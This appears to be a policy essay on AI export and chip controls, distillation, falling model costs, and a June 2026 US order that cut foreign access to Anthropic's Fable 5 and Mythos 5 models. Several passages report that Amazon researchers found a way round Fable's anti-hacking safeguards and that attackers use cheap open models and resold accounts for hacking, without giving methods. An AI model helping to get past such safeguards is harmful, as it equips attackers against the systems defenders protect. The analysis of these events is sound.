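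Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer still needs chips to train the smaller model. It can keep a developer within a few months of the leaders but is unlikely to put it ahead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

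An army may need only AI models that are a few months behind the best. Reuters found more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers with military links had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These documents don't show whether the Chinese armed forces use such systems. Still, the American controls were meant above all to stop researchers like these.

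### When a $1,000 task costs $10

Even a model that only its maker can run doesn't keep its abilities scarce for long, because later models do the same work for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost 1,000 ÷ 13^*t* dollars after *t* years. To bring it down to $10, the cost has to fall 100-fold:

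13^t = 100, so t = ln 100 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 4.61 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.8 years, or about 21 and a half months.

| Months from now | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $277 |
| 12 | $77 |
| 18 | $21 |
| 21.5 | $10 |
| 24 | $6 |

The rate is an average, and some abilities get cheaper much faster. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. A task that today's models can't do at any price has no starting cost, so the formula can't predict when a model will be able to do it.

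These are running costs, which a user pays for each task once the model exists. The developer pays the training cost beforehand, and it can be enormous. McGuire mentioned private speculation that DeepSeek's real cost in early 2025 was closer to $500 million than to the small sum the company reported. Running costs fall partly because developers learn to make smaller models that score as well as last year's large ones. Somebody still has to pay to train the large models that advance the frontier, and each new generation takes more computing power.

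Chip controls can make it harder for a government to train its own frontier model, but they do less to stop a criminal who downloads a finished model, because he pays only to run it. If each attempt at a task costs $1,000, he can try ten times with $10,000. Once an attempt costs $10, he can try a thousand times, so he doesn't need a high success rate.

### Cheap open models and the value of delay

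On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the methods were not new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

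Chip controls could have done little about this, because the open models were already public and the resellers had found a way around the companies that restrict access to their models. The report is also a reason not to rely on customer checks, since a stolen or resold account looks much like any other.

The case for chip controls is that they can still delay rivals. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy, considers what Washington should do if rivals can catch up easily. If they catch up through distillation, theft or the spread of new methods, chip controls are less useful but still slow them down. If China builds a good supply of its own chips, the controls become nearly useless. Huawei's output suggests that China was still far from that in 2026.

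How much this time helps depends on how defenders use it. Encouragingly, the British agency found that good practice is enough to resist most of the attacks it has seen, so defenders don't need a new invention. Suppose that criminals get an open model as good as Mythos eight months after Anthropic announced it. A bank that repairs its software every month will have had eight chances to fix the flaws that Mythos found, while a water company that leaves its systems alone for years will probably have fixed none of them.

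## The June 2026 order to cut foreign access to two AI models

Anthropic had been restricting access to Mythos for two months before the US government intervened. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on sale. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave a preview to about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, a post on his software blog that day, Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

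By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over fifteen countries, including operators of power, water and health systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company looked for organisations whose software could cause great harm if attacked, and it thought an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It therefore gave more weight to a partner's role than to its nationality.

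Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI may have got there sooner. On 26 June, eleven weeks after Mythos appeared, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners because the White House had asked it to limit a model with such advanced abilities (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). The request shows what officials feared, but a test of the model would be stronger evidence. The evidence on Chinese developers conflicts, since Jamison reported a possible match in June and Mallaby doubted it.

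### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

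Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told officials that his researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that he mentioned it on a call arranged for another purpose, and that officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Politico heard instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Either way, Amazon was an unusual informant. It had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied its computing, but it also sold competing models, according to AI Central (2026) in *Investor and Informant*.

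On Friday 12 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials, who wanted him to withdraw the model voluntarily. A White House official told Politico that "export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. A person familiar with the company's position said that nobody had begged, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat.

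At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
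| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Order lifted, public access from 1 July | US institutions, with foreign partners still waiting |

Accounts differ on how many organisations lost Mythos 5. The French technology site Clubic reports that about 150 had it, in countries including France, Germany, Japan and India. Anthropic mentioned only "a small number" of partners. It had announced the 150 ten days earlier, and some may still have been going through its security checks.

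Lutnick's order to cut foreign access never operated as written. For two weeks, Americans lost access along with everyone else. When he restored access for some users on 26 June, he chose them by organisation and included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). We can therefore learn a good deal from the episode about whether a government can sort an online model's users by nationality, but very little about what would happen if it succeeded.

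### Deemed exports

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, American law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. For example, if a Canadian on a work visa reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

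Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence. It takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of chips to China.

The rule is a doubtful fit for an online model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, design or code. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The department's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. But export rules already let companies give foreign staff in America the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can recover source code from it with a lot of work.

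Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal theory at least plausible because some of the models' answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. However, that would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

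The order was also hard to obey because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. It already blocks use from inside China, but a block based on location can't distinguish a Canadian in Ohio from her American neighbour. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that customers build models into sales software, coding tools and automated agents, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Anthropic sees the customer's account, so complying would require every customer to know the nationality of each employee and contractor who might reach the model through another program.

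HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship and nationality data. Anthropic could therefore probably apply a future order more selectively, but it would still have to trust what customers told it. Anyone willing to set up a front company to buy chips would also be willing to lie about their nationality.

The ban on foreign staff was probably the least sensible part. As Rozenshtein notes, it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

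### Why the government acted and why Anthropic objected

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not say how. Other officials talked about the failure of the safeguards, which David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Some also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Published accounts of the dispute include no evidence of this, and Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it with the company.

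Congress got a slightly fuller explanation in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said a different part of the department did such assessments, and that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision because the law didn't require it.

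The government's best argument is that it had to act before it could be sure. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls it the conservative choice to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. This makes a lot of sense for model weights, because nobody can undo a leak. It makes less sense for a model that runs on its maker's computers, since the maker can block a newly discovered trick for all users at once. (Any attack code that somebody had already obtained would stay out there, of course.)

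Anthropic had a financial interest in playing down a fault in its main product, since it had just raised $65 billion from investors and filed to sell shares to the public. In its statement of 12 June, the company called the fault narrow and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. It said that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

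Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found every flaw Amazon had reported. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same.

Those are the company's own tests, but some outside evidence supports them. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists also signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

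This is the old problem of foreign availability. If a Chinese model could already do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, barring foreigners from Fable did not keep anyone from having that ability. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including whether he had tested all models against the same standard. The objection is much weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so Lutnick would have had a stronger case for restricting Mythos 5 alone.

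Another explanation is that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so its worry about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. The feud might explain why the government threatened Anthropic, but not OpenAI, with prosecution.

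European politicians mostly saw the order as an attack on Europe. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disagrees. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, but no American law gave them a quick way to force that. Export controls were the strongest tool available, and they apply only to foreigners. The nationality rule was therefore probably a by-product of the law. He still thinks it was a poor filter, since it blocked a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal.

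That account is convincing for 12 June, but it explains less well why Washington then refused a British request for an exemption and restored access for American institutions first. Security may explain part of the delay, since Semafor reports that officials thought some Mythos partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. But Britain's hospitals and banks had the same reasons as American ones to want the model back.

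### Evian and the trusted partners

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Around the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about the "trusted partners" scheme for letting chosen allies back in. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had already tried and failed to negotiate his own exemption. According to Clubic, his failure persuaded several delegations that they needed a common arrangement.

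At the working lunch on the last day, Macron and Modi warned about depending on AI that Washington could switch off, and Amodei and Hassabis proposed their American-led coalition. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a softer line. Japan Today reported that she praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly and appealed to the two economies' "mutual interest" in using the best models safely.

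The G7 leaders reached no agreement on access. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable, Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine frontier AI with financial supervisors, covering financial stability, productivity and jobs. This gave allied officials a reason to keep talking, but it did not provide a way for a bank in Frankfurt to regain access to Mythos.

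Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Some came, but through talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick created a list of "trusted partners", although they were American institutions. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to customers worldwide on 1 July, which removed most of the pressure for a special scheme. Anthropic and the US government were still discussing when Glasswing partners abroad could get access to Mythos 5.

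The phrase "trusted partners" also appears in an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order lets companies voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose who gets early access. Kessler cited this framework when he told Congress in July about the government's approach. It lets Washington choose the partners, and Clubic expected the scheme discussed at Evian to work the same way, with a status that Washington could revoke on its own.

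### What the exclusion cost

The order's clearest harm was to people defending computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Any flaw that a partner would have found with Mythos 5 in those weeks stayed open longer. Nobody has counted these flaws, and a partner that already had many others to repair may have lost little.

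Businesses also had to prepare for another order. Lawyers at HSF Kramer advised clients to review their contracts and plan for suddenly losing access to a model, and Greenberg Traurig told companies to find every internal tool that might use one. This work costs money even if Washington never repeats the order, and the easiest way to avoid it is to use a model that nobody can switch off.

Within a day of the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models, according to AI Central. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released an open coding model the same day. The following Monday, Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong rose by as much as 48 per cent and closed up 33 per cent.

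That jump is the closest thing to a measured effect of the order, but it is weak evidence. The figure comes from one newsletter and covers one company on one day, when investors were also reacting to a new model. Zhipu can't have built a model with 744 billion weights overnight, so the order changed how it sold GLM-5.2, and perhaps the release date, but not whether the model existed. The exclusion may also have hurt Chinese developers a little. AI Central argues that it stopped them from distilling Anthropic's best models, but it lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout.

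European and Canadian politicians promised more independence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Christakis records complaints from nearly every French party. On the far right, Jordan Bardella urged support for the French company Mistral, and on the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Speeches are weak evidence, though, and the main plans came before the order, so it can't have caused them. The European Commission had already unveiled a package to support European technology, and Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The order may have helped these plans get money or votes, but showing that would require comparing budgets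 and contracts from before and after the order with what governments had already intended to spend.

Much of this would also take longer than six months to appear. European satellite makers took several years to put an "ITAR-free" satellite on a Chinese rocket after Congress tightened export rules in 1999. A company can switch from one chatbot to another in an afternoon, but a government that wants its own frontier model needs data centres and many chips, most of them American.

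The order provides even less evidence about whether containment works. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so the order did not test whether controls could stop a leak. Eighteen days would also have been too short for a good test. In the earlier example, with four ways round a control and an average escape time of nine months, the control still has a 94 per cent chance of lasting 18 days (e^(−4 × 0.6/36) ≈ 0.94). Even a weak control would therefore very likely have lasted until 30 June.

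### Did the order win safety concessions?

Supporters of the order can point to what Anthropic agreed to before the government lifted the order. According to the Financial Times, as cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It promised the government earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a chance to test their safeguards before release. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is.

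These are real gains, and the timing suggests that the order sped up some of them. But Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as partly a continuation of that work. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models. So the order pushed a company that already wanted to move in roughly the same direction, and a less willing company might have gone to court.

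The new filter also rejects more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing dangerous, the filter made Fable slightly less useful for very little extra safety, but if the government is right, it fixed a serious vulnerability. According to Anthropic, Commerce Department researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original alarm harder to understand.

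The order may have had more effect on other companies. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the June framework. This puts pressure on companies to follow a framework that is nominally voluntary. OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6 but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

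Foreign governments got none of these concessions. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination", but it made its promises of early access and shared testing to the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain still lost access to the model on 12 June with everyone else.
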